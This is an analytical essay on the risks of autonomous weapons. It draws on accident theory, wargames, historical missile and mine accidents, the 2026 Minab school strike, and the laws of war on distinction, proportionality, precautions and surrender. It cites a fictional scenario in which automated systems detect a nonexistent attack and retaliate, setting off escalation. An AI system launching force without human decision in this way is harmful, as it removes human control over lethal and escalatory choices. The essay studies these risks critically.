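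His standard case is the partial meltdown at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A second valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

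The operators were in the control room the whole time and could have closed the stuck valve if they had known about it. How soon people can correct a failure therefore depends on how quickly they understand it, as well as on whether they can reach the system. A crew with a perfect radio link could watch a weapon make several wrong attacks before working out what was happening.

Scharre proposes loosening the coupling by requiring a person to approve each attack, so that one error does not automatically lead to another. He compares this to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. American regulators introduced new ones after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push a leading share index down by nearly 10% in minutes. But he points out that in a war, no one has the authority to halt both sides.

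The theory fits some weapons better than others. One Harpy's wrong dive does not cause the next Harpy to dive, so a group of them can share a fault but can't produce a cascade like the flash crash. A cascade would require weapons that react to each other or to the enemy's weapons. Scharre accepts that the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings. Calling accidents "inevitable" also doesn't specify how often they happen, so an accident every 500 years would fit the theory as well as one every month.

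Careful organisations can greatly lower the accident rate. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then began SUBSAFE, a strict safety programme. By 2016 it had lost only one more, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that armed forces in many countries could apply the same standards to all their autonomous weapons. That seems right, but it is as much an argument about which militaries should have such weapons as about the weapons themselves.

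### Human error and the average harm

People also shoot at the wrong targets, and a weapon whose worst failures do more harm can still do less harm on average. Suppose the drone that needs approval hits one wrong target in 2% of its missions, because its operators are tired or see a poor image. The drone that doesn't need approval fails in only 0.2% of missions, but hits six wrong targets each time. Over 1,000 missions, the first drone hits 20 wrong targets on average and the second hits 12. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. Where that is true, requiring approval would lead to more deaths.

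It is hard to know that the failure rate is as low as 0.2%. If the true rate is p, the chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A military would therefore need about 1,500 test missions without a failure, in conditions like those of the war, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.2%. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for these tests. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers more pessimistic than managers. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

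A low error rate can also lead to many mistaken attacks if a weapon has many chances to make them. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces each time it encounters them. Over a million encounters, it would make about 100 such attacks.

The average is also the wrong measure if harm grows faster than the number of strikes. Twenty wrong strikes in one afternoon of a tense standoff could have very different results from twenty spread over a long war.

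### Starting a war, or continuing one after a ceasefire

A Harpy cannot return, so launching one is a decision to use force. A drone that can return may patrol before any fighting has begun. Scharre argues that if such a drone selects its own targets, sending it out may amount to letting it decide whether to start hostilities, even if it works perfectly. Commanders might still prefer this kind of drone in a crisis, because it puts no crew at risk and could defend itself if the enemy jammed its communications link.

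Militaries are already exploring similar vehicles for both surveillance and attack. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on a wargame about a conflict over Taiwan in which long-range underwater drones showed promise for surveillance before a war and for swarming attacks in narrow waters. Communication underwater is difficult, so a navy that arms its surveillance drones has to decide beforehand what they may do when nobody can reach them.

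A weapon launched before a ceasefire can still strike after it begins. Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at 11:45 and a ceasefire begins at noon. The munition can fly for two and a half hours, so it could strike until 14:15. The ceasefire may even make a strike more likely, because radar crews who had switched off their sets for fear of attack may turn them back on. Negotiators can avoid this by starting the ceasefire three hours after the last launch. Such a delay is much harder to arrange when weapons stay active for weeks, or when local commanders agree to a truce by radio in ten minutes.

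Burgess Laird describes a related danger in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). An army may slow its attacks to signal restraint or make room for talks, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking. Laird's essay is an argument about future American–Russian confrontations and does not test this idea.

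These weapons may also make escalation less likely. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, proponents argue that the weapons are not escalatory because they keep soldiers out of danger. The article itself disagrees. A government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge, but this benefit disappears if an error kills people.

### What wargames have found

The best-known exercise is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the scenario, China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous systems, and players showed resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

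In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. But in the game, the conflict escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that". She also says the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends more games. One game can't show what the same players would have done with crewed ships and aircraft. People decide how the imaginary machines behave in a wargame, so a surprise for the players is weak evidence about real weapons. The problem in this game was machines that acted too quickly, rather than munitions that strike hours after launch.

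A newer exercise more closely resembles the aftermath of a wrong strike. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a standoff near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The teams first recommended rules for a new AI weapon, whose stated accuracy and crew training the researchers had randomly varied. Whatever a team recommended, the president then used the weapon, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The teams then had to plan a response to a China that sought either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

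China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With only 48 teams, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a problem for the argument that a low failure rate can justify a more severe worst case, which depends on decision-makers taking the failure rate into account. Teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the misfire chose them again afterwards in 94% of cases, compared with 65% for teams that had chosen de-escalatory ones.

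The misfire was scripted, so the game can't show how likely one is. The players represented the country whose weapon had failed, while the researchers decided how the country it hit reacted. Whether a wrong strike leads to war depends at least as much on the country that is hit as on the country that launched the weapon.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a later game in the same series in the autumn of 2025. His team advised the Chinese president on a system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests. All the groups required a human order before the system fired, and they kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became. The script had the system malfunction anyway and kill American soldiers. Keating's account is good evidence that these players were reluctant to give up control, but it doesn't show whether keeping control would have prevented the accident.

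### What would make an error a catastrophe

A failure could become catastrophic through numbers, but only if many armed weapons with the same fault and the same trigger were active at once, there were many wrong objects for them to attack, and nobody noticed and stopped them in time. A hundred anti-radar munitions could make at most a hundred wrong strikes. That would be terrible, but a commander can lower that limit by launching fewer at a time.

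The harm from a single wrong strike has no fixed limit if it starts or widens a war, but several more things have to go wrong for that to happen. The strike must hit something that matters greatly to the other side. The other side must believe the attack was deliberate, or feel unable to wait and find out. It must then retaliate, and the first country must respond in turn instead of admitting the error.

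Radars are a worrying target. Laird, drawing on the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, notes that some Russian air defences, command networks and early-warning radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on these systems that was meant only to weaken Russia's conventional forces could look like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a fictional scenario in which a system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates at once, and the other side's automated forces strike back. This escalation depends on both countries having removed people from the decision to retaliate. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter W. Singer argues that governments are unlikely to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, and that AI adds to the danger by feeding arms races, causing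 miscalculation and leaving leaders less time to think. If he is right, people will still have a chance to stop the escalation after a mistaken strike, even when nobody could stop the strike itself.

How much the chance to step in matters depends on the state of relations at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that in calm times each of the four conditions for a wider war has a 10% probability of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. A wrong strike then leads to a wider war in one case out of 10,000. If a crisis raises each probability to 50%, it does so in one case out of 16.

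## What do past accidents show about changes after launch?

Public records describe very few accidents in which something changed between launch and impact. The two best documented involve semi-autonomous anti-ship missiles of the 1980s. A person picked the target, and a radar seeker searched for it again near the end of the flight. The seeker could not distinguish the chosen ship from others, so these accidents are relevant to weapons that search for their own targets.

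### The *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships and sank a container ship, the *Atlantic Conveyor*. Brooks (2022), who had served aboard the ship as an officer, reconstructed the attack from the official inquiry, ships' logs and letters from witnesses in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*

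The pilots set out with an estimate of where the two British carriers were, based on radar tracks of Harrier jets returning to them. Near that position, they climbed twice to scan with their own radar. On the second scan they saw two large ships behind a smaller one and selected the largest, which Brooks thinks was the carrier HMS *Hermes*. They released the missiles within 30 miles of it and turned away. The missiles flew about 10 miles a minute, so their flight took three minutes at most.

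In those three minutes the British changed much of what the missiles' seekers would detect. The frigate *Ambuscade* and *Hermes* both fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that can look like a ship. *Hermes* also turned her bow towards the missiles to expose less of her hull. The *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff launchers. The agreed plan was for her to turn her stern to the missiles, but *Hermes* ordered her onto a heading of 040 degrees, which exposed her side. Brooks suspects a miscommunication. A turn *by* 40 degrees from her heading of 170 would have put her on 130, with her stern to the attack.

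The Exocets' seekers probably locked on to chaff, lost it and searched again. A lookout on *Hermes* saw a missile coming at the carrier: "Suddenly it bore to the right and hit Atlantic Conveyor." Twelve people died, and the ship was lost with all her cargo except two helicopters. The pilots could not have called the missiles back, because Exocets were fire-and-forget.

Accounts differ on which ship the pilots aimed at. The British commander, Admiral Woodward, thought they had probably fired at *Ambuscade*. According to Hansard (1983), the record of the British parliament, a defence minister said more generally that they had fired at the carrier group. The minister said the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to a ship at the edge of their search area. Neither account says the pilots aimed at the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

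The pilots probably would not have called off this strike even if they had known what it would hit. They would have preferred a carrier, but the container ship was carrying military helicopters and cluster bombs, and the commander of the British land forces considered its loss the most serious of the war. The case is better evidence of how fast a target area can change when the enemy knows that a weapon is coming. If relevant changes happened at random, once an hour on average, the chance of one within three minutes would be about 5%, but here the launch itself set off the changes. The decoys may also have confused the defenders. Six British anti-aircraft missiles exploded near *Hermes*, and Brooks thinks another British ship had fired them at the carrier's chaff.

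### The *Jagvivek*, 1988

On 12 December 1988, an American F/A-18 fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at a hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the *Jagvivek*, a 550-foot Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed a crewman.

Accounts differ on what the Navy knew at launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy had given notice four days earlier that its missile range, several thousand square miles of ocean, would be in use. A spokesman said searching the area for ships before firing was standard practice, and he would find it hard to believe nobody had done so that day. The freighter's captain said the range had given him a course to steer and told him he was clear of the area 40 minutes before the missile hit. The missile was launched beyond visual range of both the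 hulk and the freighter.

The Navy said in a statement that a Harpoon missile was fired close enough to a freighter's path for its seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target" (Deseret News, 1988). Nobody could redirect the missile after launch.

Most of the problem seems to have existed before launch, though the Navy's account implies that the ship strayed into the missile's path. The *Los Angeles Times* gives the Harpoon a range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 miles per hour, so it could have flown for less than six minutes. At 15 knots, an ordinary speed for a freighter, the *Jagvivek* would have moved at most about 2.6 kilometres in that time. She would have moved about 18 kilometres in the 40 minutes since the message the captain described. If he was right, the Navy knew about the ship and misjudged where she would be. If the Navy was right, its search either missed a 550-foot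 ship or happened too early. Either way, a careful search of the area just before firing would probably have prevented the death.

### Why the US Navy gave up the anti-ship Tomahawk

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had a guidance system very similar to the Harpoon's, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, but it flew much further. CSIS, an American think tank, puts its range at 460 kilometres. Flying that far at the Tomahawk's highest cruising speed takes about half an hour, more than five times as long as the Harpoon's longest flight. By the time the missile arrived, a moving ship could therefore be anywhere in an area nearly 30 times as large as it could with the Harpoon.

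The designers planned for this. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the missile's search pattern covered the whole area the target could have reached at top speed since launch. He classifies the missile as an autonomous weapon for this reason. The Navy put it on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, never used it in combat, and removed it from its warships in 1994.

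A history of the Tomahawk from the U.S. Naval Institute gives two reasons for the anti-ship version's short life. The fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and a fast ship could move a long way during such a slow missile's flight. The first reason concerns what the crew knew when they fired, so only the second is about changes after launch. CIMSEC generally considers a ship's movement during a missile's flight a minor problem, but it makes an exception for the Tomahawk because its flights can be so long.

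The Navy may also have withdrawn the missile for reasons unrelated to what it might find on arrival. Anonymous posters in a pilots' forum thread, *Upgrade to Tomahawk to hit moving targets at sea*, recall a shortage of money, the disappearance of most of the Soviet targets, and the Pentagon's enthusiasm for the land-attack version after the 1991 Gulf War. Forum posts are weak evidence, but the dates fit. The Navy deployed the missile even though it had known since the 1970s how far a ship can sail in half an hour, and withdrew it three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Doubt about what the missile would find was probably one reason among several, and the end of the Cold War made it easier to act on that doubt.

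The Navy has since returned to the idea of an anti-ship Tomahawk. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, newer Tomahawks can communicate in flight and accept a different target, and upgrades would let them attack ships again. In December 2023, the Department of Defense listed this version as in active acquisition.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, is the clearest public example of a government deciding not to field a working weapon partly because of how long and how widely it would search. The US military developed this small munition after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that fired and then drove off to hide. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It tested well, but Work reports that the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended engagements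 too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link could have reduced the risk, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. Work uses the case to argue that the US military can be trusted to give up weapons that are too risky, so he has some interest in presenting it this way.

### Mines in the 1991 Gulf War

Commanders who lay mines have to guess where their own troops will be days later. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined how American forces dealt with this in the 1991 Gulf War. The forces took more than 2.2 million mines to the region and used about 118,000. All the mines they used were scatterable mines, which are delivered by aircraft or artillery and designed to destroy themselves after a set period. Most types had settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.

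Even so, GAO found that some commanders were reluctant to use mines where American or allied forces might later have to pass, because they feared killing their own soldiers and blocking their own advance. GAO traced these fears to two problems. Mines and other scattered munitions failed more often than expected, so commanders could not rely on the timers. Units also did not always report, record or mark where they had put the munitions, so commanders could not rely on the map.

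The casualty figures neither confirm nor refute the fear. Of 1,364 American casualties in the war, mines caused 81, and the services attributed none of those to American mines. Mines of an unknown type, or other unexploded munitions that nobody identified correctly, killed or injured another 142 people. GAO thought American mines might have caused some of these casualties. The Department of Defense objected that there was no evidence for this.

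Accounts also differ on how many mines failed. The Pentagon said that 99.99% of its self-destructing mines worked as designed in tests. At that rate, only about 12 of the 118,000 would have failed to self-destruct on time. A contractor clearing part of the battlefield in Kuwait reported far more duds, including 746 of one anti-tank type. The Pentagon answered that it had fired only 432 mines of that type in the war. Either the contractor misidentified hundreds of objects or the military's records of what it had fired were wrong. GAO noted that many records were lost, incomplete or contradictory, and that the Pentagon supplied no better data on the duds.

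The evidence of harm is firmer for bomblets, the small explosives that cluster weapons scatter. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reported that American bomblets killed at least 25 American personnel, and that the Army attributed 16 of these deaths to improper handling. Bomblets are supposed to explode when they land, so these deaths came from a malfunction, unlike deaths from a mine that works correctly but goes off under a friendly vehicle three days after an army has changed its plans.

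The Gulf War evidence therefore concerns what experienced commanders feared more than what mines did to their forces. It suggests they took changes after activation seriously enough to do without a weapon they had in large numbers. They worried mainly about their own side, but civilians return to the land later. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* describes mines left after a war as an indefinite hazard to civilians that has hindered the return of refugees and the rebuilding of countries.

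### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The attack came at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began, and killed at least 175 people, many of them young children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other counts differ, with Iranian state media reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died.

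The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American planners believed it still did. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the school stood in the same walled compound as the base, and that it had been fenced off and converted more than a decade earlier. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of that report, US Central Command had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as a military target.

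People had many chances to stop this attack before launch. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites military experts who said that a site like this would have come from a list of fixed targets built up over decades, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. The experts said reviewers would have removed the site if they had known it was a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Those warnings appeared in the software the officials used to prepare targets.

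It is unclear how much artificial intelligence contributed. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, which is a weaker claim than the headline. Semafor's sources blamed people instead.

The time between launch and impact hardly mattered in Minab. The planners' information was more than ten years out of date, so a missile that arrived the instant someone gave the order would have hit the same school. A Tomahawk flying its full range of about 1,000 miles at its slowest cruising speed takes only about two hours and 40 minutes.

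| Case | Age of the information at launch | Flight time | When the relevant change happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantic Conveyor* | Minutes at most, from the aircraft's own radar | Up to 3 minutes | After launch |
| *Jagvivek* | Disputed; 40 minutes or more on the captain's account | Under 6 minutes | Probably mostly before launch |
| Minab school | More than ten years | Under 3 hours | Before launch |

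The two ship accidents killed 13 people in total, while the Minab strike, which relied on outdated information, killed more than ten times as many. Three cases can't establish which problem is more common, but Minab is a strong reason not to assume that a short flight makes an attack safe.

### A short and secretive record

Governments control most of the evidence. Hansard (1984) records a British defence secretary telling parliament that the government did not normally publish the reports of boards of inquiry. The National Archives list a file of witness statements on the loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor* as closed for 82 years. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*, the defence ministry's briefing to the prime minister's office on the attack stayed secret until 2012. Brooks compared the briefing with other evidence and found that it placed the frigate *Brilliant* between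 *Hermes* and the missiles, while witnesses put her five miles to the southeast.

The Minab investigation has followed a similar course. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April 2026, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. By July, members of Congress were demanding that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defense secretary had told staff to withhold the findings until at least after the 3 November elections.

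Some accidents are also much easier to notice than others. The *Jagvivek* was a neutral ship in peacetime, and its captain could talk to reporters. If a missile loses its target in wartime and falls into an empty sea, or hits a fishing boat and leaves no survivors, there may be no public record.

The other missing number is how often people have used such weapons without an accident. If the two ship accidents were the only ones of their kind, the accident rate would be 1% with 200 launches and 0.01% with 20,000. No public count shows which rate is closer to the truth, so the short list of accidents could mean that these weapons are safe, that militaries have rarely fired them, or that most accidents remain unknown.

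Work takes a more favourable view of the history, arguing that the United States has used weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades and that they have proved "effective, reliable, and safe in combat". In most of his examples, a person had picked the weapon's target or group of targets. He describes two American weapons as searching an area for targets, but the anti-ship Tomahawk never saw combat and LOCAAS never entered service, so neither could have had an accident in war. Work also says that the risk of unintended engagements is higher for autonomous weapons than for semi-autonomous ones.

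His comparison with human error is stronger. Misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, according to an analysis he cites, and human operators made most of those mistakes. In 1988, the overloaded crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. A machine that identified targets better might have prevented that. But the crew was wrong about the aircraft from the start, so the case doesn't show what happens when the facts change after a decision.

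### What carries over to newer weapons

The ship accidents happened within minutes of launch, so they can't provide an accident rate for munitions that search for hours. But the way the *Atlantic Conveyor* and the *Jagvivek* were hit is still relevant to those munitions. In both cases, a seeker that did not have the intended target in view locked on to something else. A loitering munition searches from the start for any object that fits its target profile, so this kind of substitution is part of its normal operation.

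Modern sensors may be much better than a 1980s radar seeker at telling objects apart. A seeker that could recognise an aircraft carrier might have ignored both the chaff and the *Atlantic Conveyor* and hit *Hermes*, as the pilots probably intended. One that could distinguish the target hulk from a freighter under way might not have hit the *Jagvivek* and killed a crewman. In Minab, a missile that recognised the building perfectly would still have hit the school, because the building was its assigned target.

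## What does the law require a commander to foresee at launch?

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, commanders are judged mainly by what they knew and could reasonably foresee when they decided to attack. An autonomous weapon can strike hours after that decision, so the judgment depends heavily on how far ahead the commander was required to think.

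Suppose an enemy army has requisitioned utility trucks to carry soldiers to the front. At 06:00, a commander activates a drone that carries four missiles, searches 50 square kilometres of countryside and attacks any truck of that type without human approval. At noon, it finds similar trucks carrying families out of a village. The ICRC gives almost the same example of a target profile that civilians can easily trigger.

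### The three rules, applied to the trucks

The rules that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions. States wrote them down in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, treat the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

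Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A requisitioned truck meets this test only while the army is using it. The trucks at noon are civilian objects, and anyone who knowingly attacked them would break the law.

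The commander did not know about them. But the law also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks not directed at a specific military objective. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Whether the noon strike was lawful therefore depends largely on what the commander could have expected at dawn.

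Proportionality concerns civilians near a lawful target. Suppose at noon the drone finds a truck full of soldiers with a refugee bus beside it. The attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that this is a judgement about the future. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike unpredictably causes 15, the attacker has not broken the rule as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. The text gives no rule for weighing a small chance of a very large number of deaths, which a commander often faces when a weapon will search for hours.

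The military advantage of destroying a target can also change during the search. In Schmitt and Thurnher's examples, destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front. They suggest that people could program a weapon with a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, and think one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the enemy begins a disorderly retreat at 10:00, a limit that was reasonable at 06:00 may be too high by noon, even if no civilian has moved.

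The rule on precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give a warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations. At dawn, the commander might have to ask about evacuation plans and send a reconnaissance drone over the roads first. Schmitt and Thurnher think the law would require such a flight if it measurably improved target identification and was militarily feasible.

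### From human judgement to every possible strike

The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that decision to a machine. It points out that the protocol addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, or the time and place of the strike, so people can make the legal judgement only before activation.

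Since commanders don't know which strike will happen, they have to judge every strike that could happen, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances". The ICRC concludes that users can do this only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, because otherwise there are too many possible outcomes to assess.

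If the drone can fly until 15:00, the commander at dawn has to consider which trucks might use any road in the 50 square kilometres over the next nine hours, not just whether soldiers are on the road at 06:00. Suppose the chance that the village starts to evacuate is about 2% an hour. The formula used for other relevant changes then gives a 1% chance during a half-hour search and an 11% chance by noon. The law does not specify how high a chance is too high.

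Not every part of this argument has the same legal standing:

| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions | Binding law |
| People must make the legal judgements themselves | Interpretation, which some lawyers dispute |
| Each attack begins when a person activates the weapon | Interpretation of a question on which views differ |
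| The user must assess every possible strike before activation | Inference, which rests largely on the two interpretations above |
| Use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and never directly against people | Recommendation for a new treaty |

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects the claim that the law requires human judgement. He reads the article on precautions as requiring an analysis, but not that a person carry it out. A weapon might one day do the analysis as well as a person or better. On this view, the commander could leave part of it to the drone, which would check the trucks at noon.

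But Jensen also says that states may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply these precautions. A drone that recognises only the shape of a truck can't check who is inside. His argument offers little help with such a weapon, and the commander still has to judge at dawn whether civilian trucks are likely to appear. The disagreement will matter more if weapons become able to recognise passengers reliably.

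### Why a warship is easier to judge than a truck

Some objects are military by nature, including warships, tanks, fighter jets and military radars. Others are military only because of their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

A judgement about a target's status stays valid longer for a warship than for a truck. An enemy warship at 06:00 is almost certainly still an enemy warship at noon, but a truck may drop off its soldiers at 07:00 and pick up a family at 08:00, and the sensor will detect the same truck both times. An object that is military by purpose is even harder to judge in advance, because its status depends on what the enemy intends to do with it.

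Military objects also tend to look or sound different from civilian ones. The ICRC argues that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that searches for the signature of a particular type of submarine, while a civilian truck can easily trigger one that searches for trucks. The protocol requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. Schmitt and Thurnher note that experts disagree about whether this presumption binds states that haven't joined the protocol, but think an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion about an object would be unlawful either way.

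This distinction between targets has wide support. SIPRI (2023), a research institute in Stockholm, reviewed states' submissions and held a workshop with experts. Most seemed to think that an autonomous weapon's effects are easier for a user to foresee when its targets are military by nature, though they did not necessarily all want to ban attacks on other objects. One participant argued that what matters is whether technical indicators can describe the target. This is a good point, because a sensor can sometimes detect the military use itself. If an army puts a transmitter on a hotel roof, a weapon can home in on the signal, which is evidence that the transmitter is still in use when the weapon strikes. Recognising only the hotel's outline provides no such evidence.

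Even when a target's legal status is stable, the number of civilians near it can change. A radar at the edge of a town remains a military objective all day, but a school beside it may open at eight. A judgement made at dawn would still be right about distinction but might be badly wrong about proportionality. A warship far out at sea is a much easier case because it stays a warship and few civilians are likely to be near it.

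The ICRC wants a new treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Existing law does not state such a limit, so a commander could try to show that a particular search for requisitioned trucks was lawful, for example on a road that only the army could reach.

### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

A person's legal status can change within seconds. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or are defenceless through wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so. A judgement made one minute before a strike may therefore be out of date, so it matters most that a person or a machine checks again immediately before firing.

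The ICRC doubts that a weapon can reliably recognise when a soldier is surrendering or wounded. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a rifle. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

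The ICRC therefore concludes that it is hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may, depending on the circumstances, amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly.

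In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller makes a strong case that a machine could learn to recognise surrender. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whatever the soldier privately thinks, and troops usually do this in one of a few recognised ways, such as laying down their weapons and raising their hands. Heller adds that a machine would have no life to protect, so it could wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing. He thinks critics compare weapons with an ideal human who sees accurately and never panics, rather than with real soldiers.

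The comparison with real soldiers is fair, but Heller's technical evidence is thin. One of his examples is software that classified photographs of consumer products with 94.78% accuracy. It misclassified about one photograph in 19, and a battlefield is much harder to interpret than a product photograph. His argument is also weaker for the wounded, since an unconscious soldier makes no signal.

Sassòli (2014) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that the test is whether a person indicates a willingness to surrender and the attacker becomes aware of it. If no one is watching and the weapon cannot recognise raised hands, nobody becomes aware of the surrender. The protocol partly addresses this problem, because it also protects people whom an attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as out of the fight. A commander who sent such a weapon against troops who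 were likely to surrender would therefore have trouble pleading ignorance.

Targeting objects does not completely remove the problem. If the soldiers stop their truck at 11:55, climb out and raise their hands, the drone may still attack the truck and kill them. Warship crews face the same risk. According to a commentary that Heller quotes, a ship surrenders by ceasing fire and lowering its flag, which a radar-guided missile would probably not detect.

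### When the attack begins

Most of these rules apply to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. When a soldier fires a rifle, the decision and the violence happen at almost the same time. With the drone, one could say that the attack begins at 06:00, when the commander activates it, or at noon, when it detects the trucks. One could also count four missile strikes as one attack or as four.

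The ICRC acknowledges "divergent views", but it considers each time a weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object to be a separate attack that begins at activation. On this view, the drone can make four attacks, all beginning at 06:00.

It gives two reasons. The first is that people must make the legal judgements and can make them only before activation. This will not persuade anyone who, like Jensen, thinks a machine could make some of them later. The second is a precedent from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Under its amended protocol on mines, several rules that normally govern attacks apply when someone lays a mine, rather than when it explodes. This is better evidence because it does not assume that people must make the legal judgements, though the protocol is about mines and booby traps.

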